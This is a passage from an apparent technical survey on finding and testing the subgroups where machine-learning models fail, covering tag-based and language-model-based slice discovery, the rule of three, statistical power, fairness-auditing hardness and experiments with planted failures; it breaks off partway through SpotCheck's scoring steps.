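Suppose a toxicity classifier is wrong on 10% of all comments. A developer reading its errors notices 12 that concern Muslims, and suspects that the classifier does badly on comments about Muslims in general. The evidence for this depends on which comments the developer checks:

| Comments checked | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The errors the developer noticed | 12 of 12 | 100% |
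| Comments containing "Muslim" or "Islam" | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| All comments about Muslims | 12 of 80 | 15% |

The first figure is meaningless because the developer chose those comments for being errors. The keyword search includes comments the classifier labeled correctly, but it misses indirect references, such as comments about religious politics in Saudi Arabia. The classifier made only 4 errors on the 60 indirect references. The error rate on the complete slice is 15%, and with 80 comments the difference from 10% could easily be chance. The table also suggests that the keywords themselves may trigger the errors, a narrower hypothesis that the developer could test on new comments.

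Slice discovery methods return groups that are incomplete in the same way, so Yang and colleagues see discovery as a source of hypotheses and SemSlicer as a way to test them.

The criterion also has to match what the user intends. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. After seeing them, the researcher realised that the interesting texts were about an imbalance of power, and SemSlicer produced new slices for that criterion in seven minutes.

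### Proposing hypotheses from image attributes

A model can tag each image, and a program can then search for combinations of tags on which the tested model's accuracy is low. This is the search of recorded attributes described earlier, except that nobody has to record the attributes by hand. The tags that define each slice also describe it.

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for tagging images before grouping them. In CLIP's embedding space, two celebrity faces that shared at least five of 40 labelled attributes were further apart than two random faces 34% of the time. A method that groups nearby images can therefore separate images that a person would describe in the same way.

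PRIME uses the Recognize Anything Model, an image tagger that its developers trained on pictures with captions. It drops tags that are rare within a class, which leaves about 100, and then checks every set of up to four. In one experiment, it reported a set of tags if:

- at least 30 images had all of them;
- accuracy on those images was at least 30 percentage points below accuracy on the class;
- removing any one tag raised accuracy by a minimum amount, generally 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

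The last condition keeps irrelevant tags out of the description. For example, a classifier recognised 86% of ape images but only 42% of those with the tags "black", "hang" and "branch". Accuracy on new images was 41% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two and 69% to 73% with one, so each added tag identified a harder group.

Checking on new images matters because some tag sets could fail by chance. A random group of 30 ape images would fall 30 points below the class average less than once in 50,000 times, but 100 tags form about four million sets of up to four tags. The experiment covered 88,400 images in 17 classes and found 132 failing sets in under five minutes.

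PRIME is unsuited to very rare failures. Rezaei and colleagues removed tags that appeared on too few images, and their lowest threshold was 50. Each class had about 5,200 images, so even that threshold would remove any tag found on less than about 1% of a class. The tags can also be ambiguous, since "white" might describe the animal or something behind it.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, use a language model that accepts images to invent the attributes as well:

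1. Show GPT-4 pairs of images and ask how they differ. Also ask which features could make the task harder, such as those that blur the line between two classes.
2. Fix a list of permitted tags for each attribute, such as "yes" and "no" for whether an object is partly hidden.
3. Have GPT-4 assign a tag for every attribute to every image.
4. List all slices with one tag and discard those with fewer than 10 images. Combine the survivors into slices with two tags, discard the small ones again, and continue.
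5. Remove any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice containing it. Report those at least 0.2 below the model's overall score.

HiBug2's search discards small slices early, as SliceLine's does, without missing any of the slices it is meant to find. For combinations of four attributes, it was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

HiBug2 covers backgrounds and image quality as well as the main object, which can lead to hypotheses that few people would think of. For example, one attribute recorded whether a picture of a bear contained anything man-made. The image model BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included something like a zoo fence.

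The number of slices is hard to interpret. HiBug2 reported 4,808 error slices for one object detector from only 2,481 images, so many of the slices must overlap heavily. Some are probably due to chance, because HiBug2 has no significance test. Even if a model is 78% accurate everywhere, about 5% of ten-image slices will have an accuracy at least 20 points lower.

Chen and colleagues tested whether error slices are separate problems by training an image classifier on 20 more pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared one of its two tags, and fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on those that shared neither. They concluded that error slices are not distinct bugs, though this was a single test on one slice.

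There is better evidence that the slices as a whole contain useful information. Adding 500 training images from the worst slices raised accuracy on bears from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%.

HiBug2 can also propose slices that the test data doesn't cover, either by replacing a tag in a known error slice with a similar one or by asking GPT-4 to predict where a model will fail. Average performance on these slices was 7.6% to 64.6% below the overall level, depending on the task and method. However, Chen and colleagues did not compare these slices with randomly chosen tag combinations, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to how the slices were chosen.

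### Proposing hypotheses from a language model's errors

A wrong answer from a language model usually contains more information than a wrong class from an image classifier, because the text often shows where the reasoning failed. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to diagnose these errors in two stages.

In the first stage, the diagnosing model receives a question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and writes a summary and a short label for the first major error. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfying a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one of their three possible orders as its final answer, and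 the diagnosing model labelled the error "Incomplete solution set".

In the second stage, the diagnosing model reads the labels in batches, drafts a list of categories, revises it with each new batch and assigns every label to a category. It can repeat the process within a category to form narrower ones.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this method, ErrorMap, to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, roughly a tenth of all the failures. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. These were the most common:

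| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |

The team argues that researchers have neglected the first two categories in favour of reasoning errors and invented facts. But each category's share of failures depends heavily on the choice of tests. On three difficult reasoning benchmarks, logical errors made up 35% of failures and missing elements only 8%. The team describes about 44% of the errors on those benchmarks as having little to do with reasoning, but half of these are computation errors, which many people would count as failures of mathematical reasoning.

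ErrorMap analyses only failures, so it cannot give an error rate. Its categories describe answers, and almost any question can get an incomplete answer, so there is no obvious set of successes to compare the failures with. To calculate an error rate, a developer has to turn a category into a hypothesis about the questions, such as "the model does badly when asked for every item on a list", and label all the questions that fit. Without that rate, a large number of incomplete lists may only mean that the test asks for many lists, just as a detector's many errors at night may only mean that many photographs show night scenes.

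Comparing two models on the same questions avoids part of this problem, because both had the same opportunities to fail. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the diagnoses are right, this is a real difference between the models, even though neither count is an error rate on any slice.

### Searching for failures with new questions

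ErrorMap can find only the failures that existing tests provoke. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write new questions, and concentrates on the areas where the model under test keeps failing.

1. Start with benchmark questions that the model gets wrong.
2. Choose between two kinds of search. A "macro" step asks for a question on a topic unlike those covered so far, and a "micro" step asks for a variation on an earlier question.
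3. Have GPT-5.2 write the question and work out the correct answer, with help from web search and a Python interpreter.
4. Put the question to the model under test, and have GPT-5.2 judge the answer against the correct one.
5. Repeat, choosing which earlier question to build on by its past results.

The fifth step gives each earlier question a score:

score = failure rate + β × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here n is the number of new questions generated from this one, N is the number generated from its parent in the search tree, and β controls how much the search favours less-explored questions. Suppose N is 12 and β is 0.5. A question that has led to 10 new questions, 6 of which produced failures, scores 0.85. One that has led to 2 new questions, 1 of which produced a failure, scores 1.06. The search tries the second one next because it has been explored less.

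ProbeLLM then groups the failures. GPT-5.2 writes a description of each error, and ProbeLLM embeds that description together with the question. An ordinary text embedding would place questions about databases together, whatever went wrong in each. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN finds dense regions among the combined embeddings and leaves out isolated points. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

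A language model describes each cluster from a few failures at its centre and several at its edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the model under test answered correctly. These contrasts are meant to keep the description from becoming too broad. One resulting description concerns database design. The model under test planned separate tables for books and authors to avoid storing the same information twice, but then put an author column in the book table as well.

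Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks, at a cost of less than 10 cents per question. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B's failures formed 19 clusters averaging 13 questions, whereas a similar number of failures from the original benchmarks formed only four, averaging 60. The narrower groups should be easier to turn into testable hypotheses.

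ProbeLLM records successes as well as failures, but its error rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the search is designed to return to areas where the model has failed. For the five models with published figures, HDBSCAN left 32% to 51% of the failures unclustered. Some of these are probably one-off mistakes, but others may belong to rare patterns that the search found only once or twice.

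### Fluent descriptions that may be wrong

Domino sometimes returns phrases such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which are obviously bad explanations. A language model's descriptions are fluent even when they are wrong, so a reader has less reason to doubt the bad ones.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked their diagnoses with a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91% of them. In a separate test, it chose an error's assigned category over a random one 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since a random category will often be obviously wrong.

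Results were less favourable when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions for the first stage. They read 100 pairs of labels, each with one label from the original version and one from the reworded version. In 75 pairs, the labels expressed the same idea or differed only in how specific they were, but in the other 25 they named different errors. The researchers argue that one mistake can reflect several problems, so both labels may be reasonable. If so, a diagnosis that Qwen approves is plausible but may not identify the main cause.

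The list of categories was more stable than the individual labels. With a larger sample and reworded instructions, 88% of the original categories reappeared. With a smaller model and half the original sample, only 52% did, and the new list had no category for factual errors or counting errors. These two categories together made up about 10% of the failures in ErrorAtlas, so a smaller model and sample can miss even fairly common kinds of error.

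Huang and colleagues had five computer-science students do the checking. The students judged 94% of the reference answers to be correct and agreed with every GPT-5.2 verdict they reviewed. Even a few wrong reference answers matter when a model makes few mistakes. If 6% of the reference answers are wrong and a model's apparent error rate is 30%, up to a fifth of its apparent failures could be correct answers.

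The students also saw sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time. This shows that the clusters are coherent, but a student could often have spotted the odd one by its subject without recognising a mistake the other four shared. The students rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples. A stronger test would be to write new questions that fit each description and similar ones that don't, and see whether the model fails more often on those that fit.

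The choice of language model to write test questions can affect how many failures appear. In tests of ProbeLLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% wrong when the weaker Llama 3.3 70B did. The number of failure clusters rose from six to 11. Huang and colleagues take the results as evidence that ProbeLLM works with different question writers. But a weaker writer may produce more faulty questions and answers, which would raise the apparent error rate.

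Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also acknowledge that using language models to diagnose language models is somewhat circular, because the two may share the same misconceptions. They argue that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, but accept that this may not always be true. It should help that they give the diagnosing model a reference answer and correct answers from other models, and that they tell it to leave the diagnosis blank if it finds no error, since the test itself may be wrong.

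Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong image tags will rarely change a slice's average performance. This is reasonable for a slice of several hundred images, but HiBug2 allows slices as small as ten, where three wrongly tagged images could move the accuracy by up to 30 points. The argument also depends on tagging mistakes being unrelated to the errors of the model under test, and experiments by Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest that the two are sometimes related.

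## Theory: which errors a test set can reveal

Searching a test set can reveal only the failures it contains. If the test set has no photographs of snowy stop signs, neither clustering nor reading the data will reveal that a detector misses them. Probability theory gives the number of examples needed for a rare failure to appear, and the larger number needed to distinguish it from chance.

### The rule of three

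Suppose a model is wrong on a share p of all inputs, and each test input is an independent draw from the inputs it will meet in use. The probability of no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on the error rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A detector that makes no mistakes on 300 tests could therefore have an error rate of 1%.

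The same formula gives the number of test inputs needed to see a failure. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a developer needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 10,000 inputs, the chance is only 63%. A single occurrence rarely suggests a pattern, and the developer needs about 92,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least five.

Medical researchers have used the rule for decades to interpret drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. For a slice of a test set, n is the number of examples in the slice. A model that gets all 20 snowy stop signs in a test set right could still miss about one in seven of the snowy stop signs it meets later.

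*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts reduces by a factor of nearly 14 the odds that the rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200, but reduces by only 23% the odds that it is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000.

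These calculations assume independent tests, but the examples in many datasets are less independent than they look. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) examined a speech-recognition dataset with 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. A system that mistranscribes a speaker once will probably do so again, so the dataset provides much less evidence than snippets from 4,282 separate speakers would. They found strong evidence of an effect specific to combinations of race and gender when they treated the snippets as independent, but that evidence disappeared when they averaged the results for each speaker.

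The rule of three covers one failure at a time, but many rare failures can add up. A thousand failures that each occur once in 100,000 inputs would together affect 1% of inputs. The Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen, can estimate the probability that the next input will produce a new kind of failure. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 coding sessions, the estimate is 0.12%.

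*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on this probability that stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary confidence limit loses its guarantee if the developer keeps testing and stops as soon as the limit looks good enough. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the paper's method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking.

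The basic method assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, although an extension allows for a known difference between the two. The method also requires a way to recognise each failure and decide whether it is a new kind. A failure that looks like a correct answer would not count towards the limit.

### A rare slice among ordinary errors

Even when a rare failure is in the test set, other errors can hide it. Suppose a model makes 400 errors on 10,000 test items. Ten of the items belong to one slice, and the model gets five of them wrong. The error rate is 50% on the slice and 4% overall, but the slice accounts for only five of the 400 errors.

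Someone who reads 100 of the errors, chosen at random, will see k errors from the slice with probability:

P(k) = C(5, k) × C(395, 100 − k) ÷ C(400, 100)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The reader has a 24% chance of seeing no errors from the slice, a 40% chance of seeing exactly one, and a 37% chance of seeing two or more. A reader who sees two must still notice what they have in common, among 98 unrelated errors. For a 95% chance of seeing at least two, the reader would have to read about 260 of the 400 errors.

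Automated searches can also miss a slice of ten examples, because SliceLine's default minimum size and Spotlight's usual 2% setting are both too large for it. Experiments with planted slices, described in the next section, measure how often algorithms miss small ones.

### Statistical power

A developer who notices the slice has to decide whether its high error rate could be due to chance. Power is the probability that a statistical test detects a real difference, and it depends heavily on the size of the slice.

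Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of all inputs but on 20% of the inputs in a slice. The developer flags the slice if it has so many errors that a slice with the ordinary 10% rate would have as many less than 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives these results:

| | Slice of 30 | Slice of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needed to flag the slice | 7 | 40 |
| Average number of errors at a 20% error rate | 6 | 60 |
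| Power | 39% | 99.9% |
| True error rate needed for 80% power | 29% | 15% |

With 30 examples from a slice, a developer will usually miss that the model's error rate there is twice its normal rate, but with 300 the developer will almost always detect it. If the slice makes up 0.1% of all inputs, collecting 300 examples at random means testing about 300,000 inputs.

Groups in audits are often closer in size to the smaller slice. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure for medical risk models on simulated patients. They divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as age and insurance, and by three combinations of characteristics. This produced 78 groups, with a median size of 308 patients in the held-out data. Of these groups, 54 had fewer than 500 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

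The number of patients can overstate the evidence, because only patients who have the disease can reveal how often the model misses it. Roy and colleagues therefore calculate a detectable gap for each characteristic:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ n₊)

Here n₊ is the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group. The factor 2.8 corresponds to 80% power at the 5% significance level, and 0.3 is an assumed detection rate. With 30 such patients, the smallest detectable gap is 33 percentage points.

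For age, the observed gap between groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 simulated diseases. The audit would give the same result whether the model had no age gap or the groups were too small to reveal one. For combinations of race and insurance, the formula put the smallest detectable gap at 102 points, which is more than the maximum possible gap of 100.

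The formula is only a rough guide. The gap for disability was significant for all 16 diseases, although at 9.5 points it was well below the supposed minimum of 17. One likely reason is that the significance tests pooled three simulated groups of patients.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, found a similar shortage in real hospital data. The study compared how well two models predicted deaths in intensive care, so it measured disagreement between models rather than errors as such. Even with 50,650 test patients, only 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for adequate power:

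| Subgroups defined by | Share with adequate power |
|---|---|
| One characteristic | 75.0% |
| Two characteristics | 31.3% |
| Three characteristics | 0% |

Small groups can cause false alarms as well as missed failures, because common statistical formulas are approximations that become unreliable with little data. In Adu Bonsu's simulations with 25 patients per subgroup, the procedure reported a difference in 60.6% of cases where none existed.

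### Testing many slices

Even a perfectly calibrated test produces many false alarms when a developer uses it on many slices. If a model is equally good on 1,000 slices and the developer tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will look significantly worse by chance. Suppose another ten slices are real failures and the tests have 80% power. The developer will flag about eight of these, but they will be only 14% of the roughly 58 flagged slices.

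Alpha-investing, which Slice Finder uses, is one way to limit false alarms. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests is simpler, but it makes small slices much harder to flag. In the power example, a developer testing 1,000 slices this way would need 12 errors to flag a slice of 30, and the power would fall from 39% to 1%. For the slice of 300, the power would fall from 99.9% to 86%.

How strict an audit should be depends on what the developer wants to claim. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between flagging groups on which a model may do badly and certifying groups on which it does well enough. Wrongly certifying a group can expose people to a faulty model, which is more serious than the effort wasted on a false flag. When flagging groups, they limit the expected share of flags that are wrong. They demonstrate this on COMPAS,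 a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flag groups whose false positive rate appears to be more than five percentage points above average, with the limit on wrong flags set at 10%.

For certificates, they calculate bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The margin of error in these bounds grows quickly as groups get smaller. In one of their examples, halving a group makes the margin about 1.4 times as wide if the group stays above 1% of the data, but four times as wide if it was already below 1%. The margin for a slice with 0.1% of the data is 100 times as wide as for one with 1%, so the bound gives almost no information.

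*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if the confidence intervals for the performance differences include zero. A small group has a wide interval, which will often include zero even if the model does badly on it. A developer who wants evidence of good performance should instead check that the whole interval lies within an acceptable range.

### Groups chosen for their errors

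A significance test also gives the wrong answer if it uses the same data that suggested the slice. In the earlier example from Plumb and colleagues, which is the extreme case, a method returns only the misclassified zebras and makes an accuracy of 90% look like 0%. No correction for multiple comparisons can fix this, since the method chose the pictures because the model misclassified them.

A milder form of the problem occurs even when a method returns complete groups. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate everywhere, and a developer divides the data into 100 groups of 50 examples. The worst group will typically have about 11 errors, an error rate of 22%. On a new sample from the same group, the expected error rate is 10%.

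Testing the failure hypothesis on fresh examples solves this problem and also removes most false alarms. In the earlier example, a second test at the 5% level would again flag only two or three of the 50 harmless slices flagged by chance, but about six of the eight real failures.

The fresh examples must represent the complete slice. Yang and colleagues note that models often do not underperform on the complete slice. Johnson and colleagues used each description as a CLIP query to find new images, and labelled up to 40 matching images by hand. A person can reasonably label 40 images, but if the model gets 20 of them right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

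### Why searching every subgroup is hard

Even with more data, there may be too many groups to check. Thirty yes-or-no attributes can combine in more than a billion ways. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied whether an algorithm could find a badly treated group among so many without testing each one.

They begin with a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the acceptance rates are:

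| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier looks fair when race and gender are checked separately, so a search that subdivides only groups with unusual rates would stop before reaching Black women.

Kearns and colleagues score each group by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. They include size because nobody can reliably estimate a tiny group's rate, but this makes rare slices easy to ignore. The slice of ten items in 10,000, with an error rate 46 points above average, would score 0.00046. If an auditor tolerates scores up to 0.01, any group smaller than 1% of the population will pass, however badly the model does on it.

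The amount of data needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations. The main obstacle is computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair group is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm receives labelled examples and a collection of possible rules. If some rule in the collection predicts the labels better than a coin flip, the algorithm must find a rule that also does, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that there may be no rule that fits the labels perfectly.

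The connection comes from treating the classifier's decisions as the labels to predict. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Predicting "accepted" for members of that group and "rejected" for everyone else is right 62% of the time. A group that the classifier treats unfairly therefore provides a rule that predicts its decisions better than a coin flip. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions better than a coin flip, the classifier must treat either the people the rule picks out or everyone else differently from the population as a whole.

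The result depends on several assumptions:

- The data are independent draws from a fixed population.
- For every group in the collection, the collection also includes everyone outside that group.
- The classifier accepts exactly half the population. In the version of the theorem for false positives, it wrongly accepts half of the people it should reject.
- The collection of groups is large but not unlimited. Otherwise "everyone the model got wrong" would count as a group, and every imperfect model would be unfair to it.

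Weak agnostic learning is hard for some simple collections of groups, including those defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve every such auditing problem in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. SliceLine's exact searches are consistent with this result because they limit the size of the groups and often the number of conditions, and they can still take very long on difficult data.

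Later work shows that the difficulty remains even when the data follow a normal distribution. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves a similar result for such data when groups lie on one side of a flat boundary. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend it to boundaries that pass through the centre of the data. Each group then contains half the population, so the difficulty does not come from the groups being rare. Their proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard to solve.

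Kearns and colleagues showed that auditing a model for unfairly treated groups is computationally equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case, but they note that machine learning routinely succeeds on such problems. The equivalence also applies to individual datasets, so if an ordinary method such as logistic regression can learn to predict a model's decisions from people's attributes, an auditor can use it to find unfairly treated groups in the same data. They successfully used simple regression methods to look for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

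This reply is a convincing reason to try such methods. The hardness proofs rely on models in which the unfair group is hidden much as a cipher hides its key, and ordinary failures are unlikely to be hidden so well. If a method finds a group, anyone can check the result on new data. But because the method has no guarantee, a bad group may still exist when it finds nothing.

### Getting more evidence about small slices

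We can learn more about a small group by using data from related groups. Herlihy and colleagues tested this on hospital records of people with diabetes. Their test sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and only six were both over 80 and Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

Their method, structured regression, predicts the model's performance on each group from the group's characteristics. It fits the parameters by minimising:

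Σₐ (nₐ ÷ σ²) × (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

Here Zₐ is the performance measured on group a, nₐ is the number of patients in the group, and σ² measures how much results vary between patients. The list φₐ contains the group's race, age and gender, a separate marker for that exact combination, and averages such as the number of recent hospital visits. The parameters θ₀ and θ are used to turn this information into an estimate. The penalty λ controls how much data from other groups affects each group's estimate. When λ is zero, each group's estimate is its own measured result, and when λ is very large, the estimates are the same for all groups.

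Structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that pull each group's result towards the average did almost as well. But the confidence intervals from structured regression were at most about 20% narrower than the standard ones. They were still too wide to show whether the share of high-risk patients the model missed differed between groups.

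The approach works best when similar groups have similar results, which may not be true for an unusual failure. Suppose groups' true error rates typically vary by about five percentage points around an average of 4%. If a model gets five of ten items wrong in one group, empirical Bayes, one of the older methods, estimates that group's error rate at about 22% instead of 50%. This estimate is sensible if the five errors were partly bad luck, but too low if the group really is an exception. Structured regression can also underestimate the error rate of an exceptional group, and it requires someone to define the groups in advance.

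Targeted sampling collects more examples of a chosen slice. A developer who suspects that a model fails on snowy stop signs can search for snowy photographs instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. This assumes that someone has thought of the slice and that the search finds typical members of it. A search tool such as CLIP may favour photographs with obvious snow and miss those where snow partly covers the sign.

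Estimating overall performance from targeted samples also requires weighting them. If a slice makes up 0.1% of real inputs but half of the test set, and the error rate is 50% on the slice and 4% elsewhere, the overall error rate will be 27% on the test set but about 4% in actual use.

Generated examples can help when real ones are too rare or dangerous to collect. A developer could use templates to write sentences, or an image generator to add snow to photographs. The results are useful only if the generated examples have the right labels and resemble real ones in the ways that affect the model. Generated snow, for example, might cause errors that real snow would not. Generated examples can also be very similar to one another, so 10,000 sentences from one template provide less evidence than 10,000 independent tests.

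A search that adapts to the model's answers can be more efficient than a random sample or a fixed set of generated examples. Kaur imagines a procedure that exposes a problem in 90% of unsafe models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. One run that finds nothing is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers in a test that distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. However, this calculation requires knowing how often the procedure detects real problems, which a developer can learn only by trying it on models with known failures.

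## Controlled experiments with planted failures in image models

To measure how often a search finds real failures, experimenters need models whose failures they already know. Nobody has a list of an ordinary model's failures. Chen and colleagues write, "Error slices have no ground truths." If a method returns photographs of zebras at dusk and nobody has reported that failure before, it may be a false alarm or a discovery. Misses are even harder to count, because nobody knows what the method should have found.

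Experimenters plant failures by altering the training data so that a model does badly on a slice they choose. They then run slice discovery methods on the model and compare the slices these methods find with the one they chose. Most of these experiments use image classifiers.

### How Domino's developers planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one slice whose members they knew. Photographs from CelebA and ImageNet account for 984 settings, chest X-rays for 221 and recordings of brain activity for 30. They imitated the three common causes of error slices:

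| Kind of slice | How they planted it | Range | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Make one subclass scarce within its class | 1% to 10% of the class | 202 |
| Correlation | Select examples so that the label and another attribute tend to occur together | Correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Noisy label | Mislabel part of one subclass | 1% to 30% of its labels | 327 |

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, of which half contain a bird and half contain sky. If the two are uncorrelated, each of the four combinations of bird and sky has 250 photographs. With a correlation of 0.6, 400 photographs contain both, 400 contain neither, 100 contain only a bird and 100 contain only sky. The error slice is the 200 photographs that contain one but not the other. In a balanced dataset like this, the slice's share of the data is (1 − correlation) ÷ 2, so it falls from 40% to 10% as the correlation rises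 from 0.2 to 0.8. These slices are much larger than the rare slices.

Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a setting only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice than elsewhere. A trained model may also have failures that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. They therefore repeated the tests with simulated predictions, drawn at random to match a chosen accuracy. For photographs, the predictions were right 40% of the time on the slice and 75% of the time elsewhere. The simulated predictions contain only the planted failure, but their errors do not come from a real model.

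The score was precision-at-10 for whichever returned group matched the planted slice best. Picking the best match afterwards favours methods that return many groups. If a slice makes up 20% of the data, a random group of ten examples will include two of its members on average, but the best of ten such groups will include about four.

### Domino's results

Domino identified only 36% of the planted slices, even though its own developers had designed the test. No earlier method identified more than 23%. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find.

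Eyuboglu and colleagues gave all the clustering algorithms the same embeddings to compare the algorithms alone. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's precision-at-10 averaged 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. On correlation slices, however, dividing the examples by confusion-matrix cell worked better than Domino.

This makes sense if a model relies heavily on the misleading cue. A bird detector that responds only to sky will miss the birds in images without sky, so its false negatives are exactly the slice. A rare subclass is harder to spot this way. If it makes up 5% of a class, and the model misses 60% of it and 25% of the rest, it accounts for only 11% of the false negatives. A developer who suspects a misleading cue should therefore look at the confusion matrix before trying anything more complicated, though someone still has to notice that the missed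 images have no sky.

With simulated predictions on photographs, CLIP scored 0.57, nine points more than BiT, the embedding trained only on images. This difference disappeared with trained models. The results with trained models are more useful to a developer, so CLIP's main advantage for photographs is that Domino can use it to describe slices in words. On brain recordings, an embedding trained on recordings paired with doctors' reports did better with both simulated predictions and trained models.

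Domino's top-ranked description contained the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of the rare settings for photographs, 41% of the correlation settings and 39% of the noisy-label settings. The name was among the top ten descriptions in about half the settings or slightly more. These rates are impressive given that Domino chose from thousands of phrases. But the planted slices came from existing categories and attributes, which usually have short names. A natural failure, such as stop signs partly covered by snow, may not match any phrase on the list.

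### SpotCheck and a complete list of failures

Domino's tests could not measure false alarms on trained models, because a group that matched no planted slice might still be a real failure. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to solve this problem. It generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in features such as colour, size and texture. They train a small classifier, ResNet-18, to detect whether a picture contains a square.

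Each of the 100 main configurations had one to three planted slices, such as pictures with a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text. To plant a slice, the team gave every training picture in it the wrong label. The trained models were almost never right inside the planted slices and were right about 99% of the time outside them, which rules out other substantial failures.

Five to seven features defined each slice. Each feature takes one of two values at random, so a slice defined by five features contains about 3% of the pictures, and one defined by seven contains about 0.8%.

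Even a complete list can be ambiguous. Suppose the planted slices are "orange squares" and "blue striped squares", and a method returns "striped squares" and "plain orange squares". Both pairs cover the same pictures, but the method would get no credit. Plumb and colleagues avoided this by making any two slices in a configuration differ on at least two features.

They scored the methods in three steps:

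1. A returned group belongs to a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's pictures come from that slice.
2. A method covers a slice if the groups belonging to it together contain at least 80% of the slice.
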